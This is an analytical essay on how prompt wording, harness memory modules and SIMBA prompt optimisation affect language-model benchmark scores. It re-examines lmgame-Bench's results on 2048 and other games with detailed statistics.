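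A judge model has its own prompt. Hua and colleagues got similar results with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, but they did not test different wordings of the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which one judge graded four models using five versions of its instructions. On SQuAD v2, a reading test with definite correct answers, the average agreement between the five versions' rankings was only 0.18 on Kendall's tau, a scale like Spearman's. GPT-4o ranked from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. Close scores could explain some of these changes, since the test used only four models and samples of 100 answers. Still, a judge that removes the effect of the question's prompt may introduce an effect from its own prompt, which *JudgeSense* (2026) argues should be measured.

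The objection also applies only to changes in the instructions, the layout and the solved examples, which are what Hua and colleagues varied. They didn't change the test questions themselves, so their results can't show what happens when someone rewrites a question or makes a typing error in it.

### How newer models respond

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made four types of change to the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and the text around them. Changes to words include typing errors, split words and extra spaces. Padding adds symbols such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The fourth type is paraphrases of the questions, written by GPT-4o. In a checked sample, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

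The table gives the percentage-point drop in accuracy from the unaltered benchmark to the worst variant of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
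| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding, the closest of these to the changes in FormatSpread, had little effect on the two commercial models but a large effect on the small open ones. Except with GPT-5, paraphrases hardly mattered, perhaps because language models write in a regular style, which could make a paraphrase easier to understand than the original. Damaged words lowered every model's accuracy by several points. These results are worst cases from single runs, so they overstate the effect of a typical change and include some noise. Some of the losses may also come from answers in the wrong form, since the models had to answer with a letter.

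Models that reason at length before answering are often less sensitive to instructions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight such models 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance test with three very different prompts. One asked for the answer, one described an expert teacher and prescribed a method, and one allowed only a single letter in reply. No model's accuracy differed significantly between the prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

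Scores that high leave little room for a prompt to help or harm. The two weakest models, which scored between 57% and 63%, are more informative, and their averages still moved by no more than 1.5 points. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of them had seemed very sensitive to the prompt, scoring 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts. That difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set. With eight models and a small test, one such result can easily arise by chance.

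Reasoning doesn't always remove a model's sensitivity to wording. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step about questions with damaged words, the average drop in its score only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge from images how well a robot has followed an instruction. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 became less sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more sensitive.

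Strong models also do well when the problem itself changes form. In *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, all models had similar accuracy on computer-generated questions and on natural-language rewrites of them. For GPT-5.1 and two other relatively weak models, the share of problems solved in both versions was lower than the accuracy on either version. This may reflect run-to-run variance rather than wording, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time will often fail one of two attempts at the same text. The share solved in both versions should therefore be compared with pass^2 on a single version, which is the share of problems solved in both of two attempts.

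*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar result for a test of decision-making. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the prompts, and 262 rewrites passed a check by two other models. Across the four models tested, the rewrites caused no statistically reliable change in the behaviour under study.

Very small models can still be sensitive to wording. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 on a task with one wording and 0.551 with another that meant the same. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues found across 132,000 prompt variants that higher average performance goes with lower variance. This is partly because scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

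Sensitivity to layout and ordinary rewording appears to have shrunk for strong models on questions with definite answers. The rate of decline is unclear because the newer studies use different tasks, prompt changes and grading methods from FormatSpread. The evidence is also weaker for open-ended tasks, where no correct answer constrains the score.

### Shared shifts and changed rankings

In the study by Romanou and colleagues, changes to words lowered the scores of the six open models by 7 to 9 points each, which is close to a pure prompt effect, one that moves all models alike. The rankings before and after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation had a correlation of about 0.9. Padding affected the same models much more unevenly, lowering their scores by 5 to 22 points, and did more to reorder them. With quotation marks or blank lines as padding, the correlation was about 0.65.

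Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the order of the six models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, including swaps between models with almost equal scores, and each score comes from one run. It shows that exact rankings are fragile, but not how often a clear lead disappears.

The wording of a prompt still strongly affects current models' responses in at least one open-ended task. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to describe a creature from another planet. Each model wrote 30 descriptions from the original prompt and 10 from each of five rewordings. Three judge models then counted how many of ten features, such as body symmetry and means of movement, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth.

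The published averages make it possible to separate shared shifts from model-specific ones. For each rewording in the table, the average change measures the shift shared by the ten models, and the standard deviation measures how much the change differed between them. The last column compares each rewording's ranking of the models with the ranking from the original prompt.

| Rewording | Average change | Standard deviation of changes | Rank correlation |
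|---|---|---|---|
| A: "organism" instead of "creature", among other edits | +2.38 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| D: asks what the creature looks like and how it lives | +0.45 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| E: "envision" and "alien world" | +0.24 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Some of the differences between models must be run noise. With the original prompt, the scores of single descriptions typically have a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. Even if the rewording has no effect, the difference between an average of 30 descriptions and an average of 10 therefore has a standard deviation of 1.75 × √(1/30 + 1/10), or about 0.64 points.

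Rewording A raised all ten scores, by 1.0 to 3.7 points on a ten-point scale, and mostly preserved the ranking. It may have changed the task slightly, since "organism" includes plants and microbes, which differ from typical animals in many of the ten features. Rewording E changed the ranking most, but its model-specific changes were barely larger than the expected noise. Several models had nearly equal scores with the original prompt, three of them between 3.07 and 3.20, so small random changes were enough to reorder them.

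Of the three rewordings, D gives the best evidence of a prompt-model interaction, although it changed the ranking less than E did. The model-specific changes in score under D were almost twice as large as noise would produce. Mistral Large 4 gained 2.8 points and moved from second place to first, while GPT-6 Astra lost 0.9 points and fell from ninth to last.

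## Fixing what a game-playing agent is shown of its past moves

If two teams present an agent's past moves to it differently, their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. *lmgame-Bench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore standardises its prompts in two stages. The format of the move history is first set by hand, and a program then rewrites the instructions around it.

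### One turn of 2048 in the fixed format

At turn i, the variable part of the prompt in *lmgame-Bench* has this form:

[{J from turn min(0, i − N) to turn i − 1}, Rᵢ₋₁, sᵢ]

J is the list of past turns. Each entry, [sⱼ, aⱼ, rⱼ], gives the game state at turn j, the action the agent took and the reward it received. Rᵢ₋₁ is a short written reflection on the play so far, and sᵢ is the current state. The model replies with the next action, aᵢ.

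The table gives an invented example for turn 12 of a game of 2048, with a list of two past turns. Slashes separate the rows of the board, and 0 marks an empty cell.

| Part of the prompt | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Board at turn 10 | s₁₀ | 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 2 / 4 0 0 2 / 16 8 4 2 |
| Move and reward | a₁₀, r₁₀ | down, 4 |
| Board at turn 11 | s₁₁ | 0 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 / 4 0 0 2 / 16 8 4 4 |
| Move and reward | a₁₁, r₁₁ | left, 8 |
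| Reflection | R₁₁ | Left merged the two 4s into an 8 beside another 8. Merge the 8s next and keep the 16 in its corner. |
| Current board | s₁₂ | 2 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 2 / 4 2 0 0 / 16 8 8 0 |

Once the agent has moved, the harness adds turn 12 to the list and drops turn 10.

The min in the formula should almost certainly be max, because the text beside it describes a list of the "past N turns". With N = 5, min(0, i − N) would start the list at turn 0 when the game reaches turn 12, so the list would include the whole game so far. At turn 3, the list would start at turn −2, which doesn't exist. With max(0, i − N), the list starts at turn 7 when the game is at turn 12, and at turn 0 when it is at turn 3. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, contains the same formula.

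The two versions would make very different tests. Over a 200-turn game, the prompts would contain 19,900 past boards in total with min, but 985 with max and a window of five. Neither paper gives the value of N. The code, lmgame-org's *LMGame Bench and Gaming Agent* (2025), has a separate configuration file of agent settings for each game, so reproducing a score requires checking the code as well as the formula.

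### What the format does and doesn't equalise

A fixed format gives every model the same number of past turns, in the same order, with the same kinds of information about each. It also limits how much small differences in the model's wording can affect later turns. Unlike in the coding harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the list of past turns contains the agent's moves but not the reasoning it wrote before them. The agent can therefore word its reasoning differently in two runs and still be shown identical lists, as long as it makes the same moves and the same random tiles appear.

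Fixing the format doesn't make the moves the same in every run. Suppose a second run reaches the same board at turn 11, but the agent plays down instead of left. Nothing merges, the reward is 0, and the prompt for turn 12 has a different last entry, reflection and board. With a window of N turns, this move disappears from the list after N more turns, but its effect on the board can last for the rest of the game.

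Stronger players therefore read records of better play. An evaluator could remove this difference by giving all models the same recorded positions and comparing their next moves. That would be a cleaner test of single decisions, but it wouldn't measure how well a model copes with the results of its own mistakes.

### Reflections written by another model

OpenAI's o3 writes the reflections for every agent in lmgame-Bench. The harness sends o3 the recent history and asks for fewer than 100 words on how the last action changed the board, whether it was effective, what problems to watch for and what to do next.

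In a case study of 2048, the designers found o3's reflections more specific than those of GPT-4o, an older model. The published examples contain errors from both models. A GPT-4o reflection includes praise for keeping the agent's highest tile, a 256, in a corner, although the tile is in the third row of the board. An o3 reflection describes a move that combined two 2s into an 8, which is impossible under the rules.

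The reflections can also recommend moves. In one example, o3 advises the agent to "keep sliding Right/Down" and to avoid up unless desperate. An agent's score therefore depends partly on o3's skill at 2048 and on how readily the agent follows advice. Using o3 for every agent standardises the source of the advice, but the advice helps an agent more if it would not have found the move itself. The reflections also add variation between runs, because o3 can write a different one about the same history.

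### Scores with and without the record

The designers tested six models on 2048 and Sokoban with the harness's memory and perception modules switched on or off. The memory module adds both the list of past turns and o3's reflection. The perception module replaces the screenshot of the board with a text version taken from the game's internal data.

In these tests, a 2048 score is ten times the base-2 logarithm of the points collected, so a gain of 10 means twice as many points. A game ends early if the board stays the same for ten turns in a row. The table gives averages over three games. The first three models reason at length before answering.

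| Model | Neither module | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

Used alone, the memory module raised the scores of the three non-reasoning models by an average of 45 points and those of the reasoning models by an average of less than 3. The difference between the two averages is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to run-to-run variation.

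Llama 4 Maverick scored 44.6 on 2048, which corresponds to about 22 points, or roughly five merges of the smallest tiles. A program that moved at random averaged 100.4, or about 1,050 points. Bad planning alone can hardly account for a result so far below random play, which suggests a simpler explanation than the designers' conclusion that memory is essential for planning in 2048.

The rule about ten unchanged turns probably can. If an agent chooses a direction in which no tile can move, the board stays the same. Without memory, the next prompt is also the same, and the agent is likely to repeat the move until the game ends. With memory, the agent can see that its last move changed nothing. Zhang and colleagues also report that non-reasoning models tend to repeat invalid moves without a memory module. The three models scored between 98 and 107 with the module, close to random play, so the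 module seems to have kept them from getting stuck without making them good players.

A harness could prevent many of these failures without showing the agent any history. *BotzoneBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models play against conventional game-playing programs, includes the legal actions in its prompts. It leaves out instructions on how to reason, in order to measure strategy rather than the effect of prompt engineering. The templates in lmgame-Bench, by contrast, include strategic advice such as keeping the highest tile in a corner.

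In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and the score is the number of boxes in place before the first deadlock. Memory alone made almost no difference. With or without it, o4-mini averaged 1.3 boxes and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0 to 0.3. Perception alone raised the three models' averages to 5.3, 6.0 and 0.7 respectively. The three non-reasoning models scored zero under all four conditions, so their Sokoban scores can't be used to measure the effect of either module.

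Zhang and colleagues add results for Tetris and for Candy Crush, in which the player has 50 moves to line up and clear matching candies. In Candy Crush, adding memory alone again helped the non-reasoning models more, raising their scores by an average of 62 candies, compared with 23 for the reasoning models. When the models already had the perception module, adding memory helped the reasoning models more, raising their scores by an average of 233 candies, compared with 61 for the non-reasoning models. Much of the 233 comes from o4-mini, whose score rose from 32 to 487. The 32 is suspiciously low, since o4-mini scored 111 with neither module. Without o4-mini, the reasoning models' average gain is 122, still twice that of the non-reasoning models.

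In Tetris, adding memory to perception lowered o4-mini's average from 38.0 to 25.3. Each average covers three games, and the standard deviations were 11.3 and 8.5, so the drop may be due to chance.

All these comparisons switch a whole module on or off, so they can't isolate the effect of the format. The gains from memory could come from the list of past turns, the rewards in it, or o3's reflections. The harness can switch on the list and the reflections separately, but the published comparisons always combine them. To test the format, an evaluator would keep the text board on and change one feature at a time, such as the number of past turns or whether the list includes rewards.

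### Whether the harness makes scores steadier

The designers also report that the harness makes performance more stable. They measure this with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

CV = standard deviation / mean × 100%

They compared the CV with and without the whole harness for eight models on four games, again with three runs in each condition. The CV was lower with the harness in 22 of the 32 pairs of model and game, but the standard deviation was lower in only 18.

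The last two columns of the table give each game's typical standard deviation, which is the square root of the eight models' average variance.

| Game | Lower CV with harness | Lower standard deviation with harness | Typical standard deviation without harness | Typical standard deviation with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| Candy Crush | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 63 | 84 |
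| Super Mario Bros. | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 501 | 754 |
| Tetris | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The two measures give conflicting results for Candy Crush because the harness raised the average scores so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean rose from 17 to 106 and its standard deviation from 18 to 53, so its CV fell from 106% to 50%. The CV measures the noise relative to a model's score, but an evaluator needs the standard deviation in candies to decide whether a lead of 50 candies is real.

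For 2048, the CV is hard to interpret because the scores are logarithms. With the harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 108.2 ± 5.8, a CV of only 5%, but a difference of 5.8 on this scale means collecting 1.5 times as many points in the game.

Three runs are too few to estimate the spread for any one model, but the typical standard deviation in 2048 fell by more than chance would probably explain. The increases in the other three games could be chance. The five models whose standard deviations fell most in 2048 had all averaged below random play without the harness. The scores of the two Gemini models, which had already beaten random play, became slightly more variable. This suggests that the harness reduced run variance mainly by preventing agents from getting stuck, rather than by giving all prompts the same layout.

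In Super Mario Bros., a fixed record of past moves can omit information the agent needs. Each action is a command and a duration, such as jumping for 10 frames, and the harness pauses the game while the model decides. According to the conference slides for *lmgame-Bench*, the model receives only one image after each action finishes. If Mario is then in mid-air, the image doesn't show how high he has already jumped. *lmgame-Bench* found that models could plan to jump over a pipe but choose the wrong duration, even with the game history in the prompt. A longer list of such images would still not show the movement between them.

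### Whether one format suits every model

The choice of modules can change a comparison between models far more than most rewordings of exam questions do. In the game 2048, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 44 points with neither module, by 0.1 with memory alone and by 7 with both. Across all six models, the gap between the highest and lowest 2048 scores shrank from 76 points with neither module to 15 with both, although the harness was designed to separate models more clearly. It did so in Sokoban, where the gap grew from 1.3 boxes to 5.3.

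The fairest condition depends on what the benchmark should measure. A game that ends after ten repetitions of an impossible move fails to measure strategy, and the memory module fixes this. But the module also hides real differences in whether models can recognise that they are stuck. The perception module raises a similar question. *GameVerse* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images, criticises earlier game benchmarks for relying on software that extracts the true state of the game as text. With such software, a model isn't penalised for being unable to read a screenshot.

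Other benchmarks give the model different information about past play. Zhang and colleagues describe two from 2024. BALROG, by Paglieri and colleagues, presents games as text, with or without an image, and includes earlier observations in the prompt. LMAct, by Ruoss and colleagues, gives the model sequences of observations and actions to imitate. Zhang and colleagues argue that their own harness goes further because it also gives the model feedback and prompts it to reflect on its failures. Each benchmark can use the same format for every model, but the models may rank differently under another format.

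The large differences between models in 2048 and Candy Crush come from adding or removing whole modules, so they don't show whether a window of five turns suits one model and a window of twenty suits another. That could happen if, for instance, one model makes better use of long prompts. Comparing the same models at several window lengths would show whether it does, but lmgame-Bench reports no scores for different values of N.

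## Two-stage prompt optimisation and its test on the game 2048

A fixed action history leaves most of a game prompt unspecified. Someone still has to explain the rules, give advice and set the answer format, and two people will do this differently. *lmgame-Bench* therefore uses a prompt optimiser in the second stage of its standardisation. This program proposes prompts, scores them on training tasks and keeps the best. The optimiser model writes the candidate prompts, and the target model is the one being benchmarked.

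### How SIMBA improves a prompt

The designers used DSPy, an open-source framework for building software around language models. A DSPy user specifies the inputs and outputs, for instance "state → action", and DSPy generates the prompt. DSPy also includes several optimisers that change the prompt's instructions and examples and measure the effect. lmgame-Bench uses one called SIMBA (Stochastic Introspective Mini-Batch Ascent). Zhang and colleagues mistakenly cite a different SIMBA, a 2019 method for optical tomography, so DSPy's source code is the best guide to how the optimiser works.

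The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of training examples and a scoring rule. With the default settings, SIMBA then repeats these steps eight times:

1. It takes a batch of 32 examples from the shuffled training set.
2. It attempts each example six times, which makes 192 attempts. The attempts use different sampling settings, and each uses a prompt drawn at random from the best versions so far and the original.
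3. It sorts the examples by the gap between the best and worst of their six scores. Examples on which every attempt scored the same go to the bottom.
4. Working down from the top, it builds up to seven new versions of the prompt. It copies an existing version and, choosing at random, either adds a successful attempt as a worked example or has a model compare good and bad attempts and write a rule for the instructions.
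5. It tests the new versions on the same 32 examples, records the best one as the winner of that step, and makes all of them available for later steps.

At the end, SIMBA runs the original prompt and up to six of the winners on the whole training set. It returns the version with the highest average score, or the original if no winner beats it.

The method only works if repeated attempts differ. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompt optimisers on eight models. It had to leave out SIMBA for one model because that model picks from a list of legal moves and has no temperature setting.

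Every attempt at a chess puzzle starts from the same position, so differences in score come from what the model wrote, but in 2048 they can also come from the random tiles. Suppose the model moves up early in one attempt and ends with 900 points, while in another it keeps its largest tile in the bottom corner and ends with 3,000. SIMBA might add the rule "avoid moving up". That may be good advice, or the second attempt may have had luckier tiles. Because SIMBA starts with the examples whose scores vary most, it can learn from the luckiest and unluckiest games.

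The scale of the scores matters too. When SIMBA draws a prompt in step 2, the probability of drawing version i is:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / 0.2) / sum of exp(sⱼ / 0.2) over all available versions j

Here sᵢ is the average score of version i. With grades between 0 and 1, the formula mildly favours higher-scoring versions. If two versions average 0.6 and 0.5, SIMBA draws the better one 62% of the time. With scores in the thousands, as in 2048, the exponentials are too large for the computer to store. On the benchmark's logarithmic scale, where typical scores are around 110, a version that leads another by one point is 148 times as likely to be drawn. An evaluator would need to rescale the scores to keep the search from settling on an early leader.

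SIMBA's default settings also suit tasks that are quick to repeat. DSPy's developers say 30 training examples can be enough to help, but advise users to aim for at least 300. In their *Tutorial* on tool use, an agent gets 35% of 300 test questions right before they optimise it with SIMBA. A game of 2048 can take more than a hundred model calls, so tests of that size are expensive.

### One prompt for all the target models

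In *lmgame-Bench*, Algorithm 1 runs SIMBA once with each of five optimiser models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. Each search lasts 20 steps and produces one candidate prompt. Every target model then plays a separate set of development games with every candidate, and the algorithm keeps the candidate with the highest mean score:

P* = the candidate P that maximises (1/T) × sum of S(P, t) over the target models t

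T is the number of target models, and S(P, t) is the average development score of model t with prompt P. The result is a single prompt for all the models. Averaging over the targets should guard against a prompt that suits only one of them. When Lesort and colleagues gave the best chess prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to seven other models, it lowered the scores of five.

A prompt can still raise the average score while making one model worse. Suppose it raises o4-mini from 4,000 points to 4,400 and lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1,600 to 1,300. The mean rises, although Gemini's score falls by almost a fifth and o4-mini's rises by only a tenth. The mean of the log scores would fall, because a logarithmic scale compares proportions.

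The algorithm also selects prompts only for a high mean score. It does not select for similar scores from game to game or between prompts, so any reduction in variance would be a side effect. The highest of five noisy averages is likely to be partly due to luck.

The pseudocode leaves out the batch size and the number of training games, which are needed to repeat the procedure. With DSPy's defaults, 20 steps would take up to 8,320 attempts per optimiser model, so the designers probably used smaller batches or parts of games. The pseudocode also shows SIMBA optimising for all target models at once, but DSPy's version has no setting for a list of target models, so the designers must have added code for this or simplified the description.

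The starting point of the search is also unclear. According to the text, the designers optimised each of two hand-written prompts, but in the pseudocode every search starts from the bare declaration "state → action". If the pseudocode were accurate, the hand-written prompts would play no part in the search, and the two optimised prompts would differ only by chance.

### What the optimised prompts look like

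The published 2048 prompts don't look like SIMBA's usual output. *lmgame-Bench* and Zhang and colleagues print the same two optimised templates, both complete rewrites with new headings, reworded rules and no worked examples. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, describes SIMBA as append-only, meaning it adds rules and examples without changing or deleting the original instructions. The chess prompts fit that description. SIMBA's prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, about 78% of them examples and the rest advice about chess. Perhaps the designers had a model tidy up the 2048 prompts afterwards, or used a modified version of SIMBA.

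The printed version of optimised template 1 also repeats the game-history slot under the board heading, so an agent using it would never receive the current board. Scores with this template are not unusually low, which suggests that the mistake is only in the printed version. Anyone copying the template would need to correct it.

Optimised instructions can also lose quality when they are extracted from DSPy for use in other software, because they rely on how DSPy handles calls to the model. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) describes a discussion with the DSPy team about this.

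The two optimised templates are much more alike than the two hand-written ones. Both optimised templates give the goal as reaching the highest possible tile, whereas hand-written template 2 asks for moves that maximise the score. They also list the same five strategies in the same order and request a "brief analysis" followed by a move, while hand-written template 2 asks for detailed reasoning about the board, the possible moves and their strategic implications. Under Messing's rule that reworded prompts should request the same amount of reasoning, the hand-written pair does not test wording alone, though the optimised pair comes closer to doing so.

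Both optimised templates resemble hand-written template 1 in structure and phrasing. Optimised template 2, like hand-written template 1, has headings for "Primary Goal", "Key Strategies" and "Avoid". If both optimised templates are in effect rewrites of the same prompt, similar scores would not be surprising.

### The test

Computer science graduate students, whom the designers describe as "equally adequate", wrote the two starting prompts. The designers then made an optimised version of each. Three target models each played three games of 2048 with each of the four prompts, using the full harness, making 36 games in total. The table gives average points and the standard deviation between games. The gap is the difference between the two averages beside it.

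| Model | Hand-written 1 | Hand-written 2 | Gap | Optimised 1 | Optimised 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,697.3 ± 548 | 1,478.7 ± 440 | 218.6 | 1,746.0 ± 518 | 1,601.3 ± 174 | 144.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,624.0 ± 466 | 2,235.3 ± 862 | 388.7 | 2,786.0 ± 290 | 2,928.0 ± 318 | 142.0 |
| o4-mini | 4,432.0 ± 1,096 | 3,680.0 ± 963 | 752.0 | 3,851.3 ± 864.4 | 4,320.0 ± 700 | 468.7 |

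Optimisation reduced the gap between prompts by 33.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 63.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37.7% for o4-mini. The designers' claim of a 33.8% to 63.5% reduction comes from these results.

Zhang and colleagues write that optimisation consistently improves average performance and reduces variance "across models and games", but the only figures they give for this are those above, which cover one game. Five of the six averages rose, while o4-mini's fell by 581 points with template 1. The mean over all six rose by 181 points, with a standard error of about 222, so the test does not show that optimisation improved play.

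On this small sample, the three models rank in the same order with all four prompts, optimised or not: o4-mini first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet second and Gemini 2.5 Flash third.

### Three meanings of "beyond one standard deviation"

The designers present prompt optimisation as the solution to variable performance. Zhang and colleagues write that even well-made prompts can lead to "performance variability exceeding one standard deviation", and they cite these results as evidence. They don't define the phrase, which could mean at least three things.

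The most natural meaning is that changing the prompt moves the average score by more than the standard deviation between games. That didn't happen for any of the three models. Average scores with the two hand-written prompts differ by 219 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with standard deviations of 548 and 440; by 389 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with standard deviations of 466 and 862; and by 752 for o4-mini, with standard deviations of 1,096 and 963.

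A weaker claim would be that the gap is larger than one standard error, which is the uncertainty of the gap itself. With three games per prompt and standard deviations s₁ and s₂:

standard error of the gap = √(s₁²/3 + s₂²/3)

For o4-mini's hand-written prompts, the standard error of the gap is √(1,096²/3 + 963²/3), or 842 points, so the gap of 752 is 0.89 standard errors. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, those of two equally good prompts would still differ by √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors on average. The last column below gives this average noise gap.

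| Model and prompts | Observed gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Average gap from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hand-written | 219 | 406 | 0.54 | 324 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, optimised | 145 | 315 | 0.46 | 252 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hand-written | 389 | 566 | 0.69 | 451 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, optimised | 142 | 248 | 0.57 | 198 |
| o4-mini, hand-written | 752 | 842 | 0.89 | 672 |
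| o4-mini, optimised | 469 | 642 | 0.73 | 512 |

All six gaps are smaller than one standard error. Researchers normally call a gap statistically significant only if it exceeds about two standard errors, or 2.8 with so few games. Five of the gaps are smaller than the average gap that noise alone would produce. The sixth, o4-mini's 752 points, is larger, but two equally good prompts would differ by at least that much in about 40% of such tests.

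The third possibility is that single games, rather than averages, fall more than one standard deviation from the mean. Some do, whatever the prompt, because about a third of the results in any bell-shaped distribution lie that far out. With three games, at least one score is always one sample standard deviation or more from their mean. The three differences from the mean add up to zero, so the largest, ignoring signs, equals the other two combined, and its square is at least the sum of their squares. By the definition of the standard deviation s, the three squares add up to 2s², so the largest square is at least s². In the borderline case, such as scores of 60, 66 and 72, the furthest scores are exactly one standard deviation (6) from the mean.

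So the claim is false for these data if it is about gaps between prompts. If it is about single results, it is true of any three games.

The same figures give an estimate of prompt variance. Half the squared gap between two averages overestimates it, because noise widens the gap, so the noise has to be subtracted:

estimated prompt variance = gap²/2 − (s₁² + s₂²)/6

For o4-mini's hand-written prompts, this is 282,752 − 354,764, or about −72,000. A variance can't be negative, so the best estimate is zero. The result is negative for all three models, before and after optimisation. The test therefore can't show that optimisation reduced prompt variance, because it found no measurable prompt variance before optimisation.

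### Whether optimisation steadied the scores

The gaps shrank for all three models, which is weak evidence for the designers' claim. If optimisation had no effect, each gap would be as likely to grow as to shrink, and all three would shrink by chance in one test out of eight.

The standard deviations are better evidence. All six fell, which would happen by chance only once in 64 tests if optimisation did nothing. They measure run variance rather than prompt variance, but reducing run variance would still be useful because it makes every comparison more precise. It would also shrink the measured gaps between prompts, even if the wording mattered as much as before. With the lower standard deviations, the average gap from noise alone falls by 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% for o4-mini, which is most of the reduction the designers report.

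It is hard to tell how far the standard deviations really fell, because each was estimated from only three games. For normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for such an estimate runs from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. The largest proportional fall was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, from 862 to 318 with template 2, but the intervals for these two figures, roughly 450 to 5,400 and 170 to 2,000, overlap widely. Some of the other falls were small, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 548 to 518. When the sizes of the falls are taken into account, chance would produce a combined fall this large in roughly one test out of ten.

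The optimised prompts might give steadier results because they call for a brief analysis and exactly two lines of output, which may leave the model less room to digress or break the answer format. The designers don't report how often agents gave invalid answers with each prompt, which would help to test this explanation.

The two prompts became more alike, which could also have reduced the true prompt variance, although the test was too small to detect a reduction. Two prompts with nearly the same text should have nearly the same true mean. This would be useful if separate teams each optimised their own prompt and then compared results. It matters less for a benchmark that gives everyone the same prompt.

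### How a prompt effect can exceed one standard deviation

Changing the prompt can still shift a score by more than one standard deviation. In the chess study, SIMBA raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.30% to 33.87%. The standard deviation was 0.62 points with the original prompt and 1.03 points after optimisation, and the second figure includes differences between three separately optimised prompts. The gain of 7.57 points is about nine times the typical standard deviation. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SIMBA found no better prompt in three attempts and returned the original each time.

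The chess result is clear partly because each run averages over 559 puzzles, which reduces the noise in a run but leaves the effect of the prompt unchanged. On a single randomly chosen puzzle, scored as right or wrong, the same gain is only about a sixth of a standard deviation.

A run in the 2048 test is one game. With hand-written prompts, o4-mini's scores have a typical standard deviation of about 1,030 points per game, so a gap of 752 points is 0.73 standard deviations. If a run were instead the average of 25 games, the standard deviation would be about 206 points, and the same gap would be 3.7 standard deviations. A prompt effect in standard deviations therefore means little unless the evaluator also states what counts as one run.

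The 2048 test is also too small to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for o4-mini's gap runs from about 1,600 points in favour of template 2 to about 3,100 points, or three standard deviations, in favour of template 1. Detecting gaps of the size observed would take dozens of games per prompt.

Lesort and colleagues found a prompt effect that was obvious on puzzles but not in play. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite play 30 short games against the chess program Stockfish with its original prompt and 30 with its best optimised prompt. Compared with Stockfish's best move, the model's moves worsened its position by an average of 56.0 hundredths of a pawn with the original prompt and 52.7 with the optimised one. The difference is not statistically significant. The optimised prompt may help only with puzzles, or 30 games per prompt may be too few to show a small improvement.

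### The gap on the leaderboard's scale

The prompt test results are in raw points, but the leaderboard uses a logarithmic score, 10 × log₂(points). With hand-written template 1, o4-mini averaged 4,432 points, which converts to 121.1, and with template 2 it averaged 3,680, which converts to 118.5. The gap of 752 points is about 2.7 on the leaderboard's scale. Differences on that scale depend on the ratio between the two point totals, so adding the same 752 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's lower total of 1,479 would raise its score by more, almost 6.

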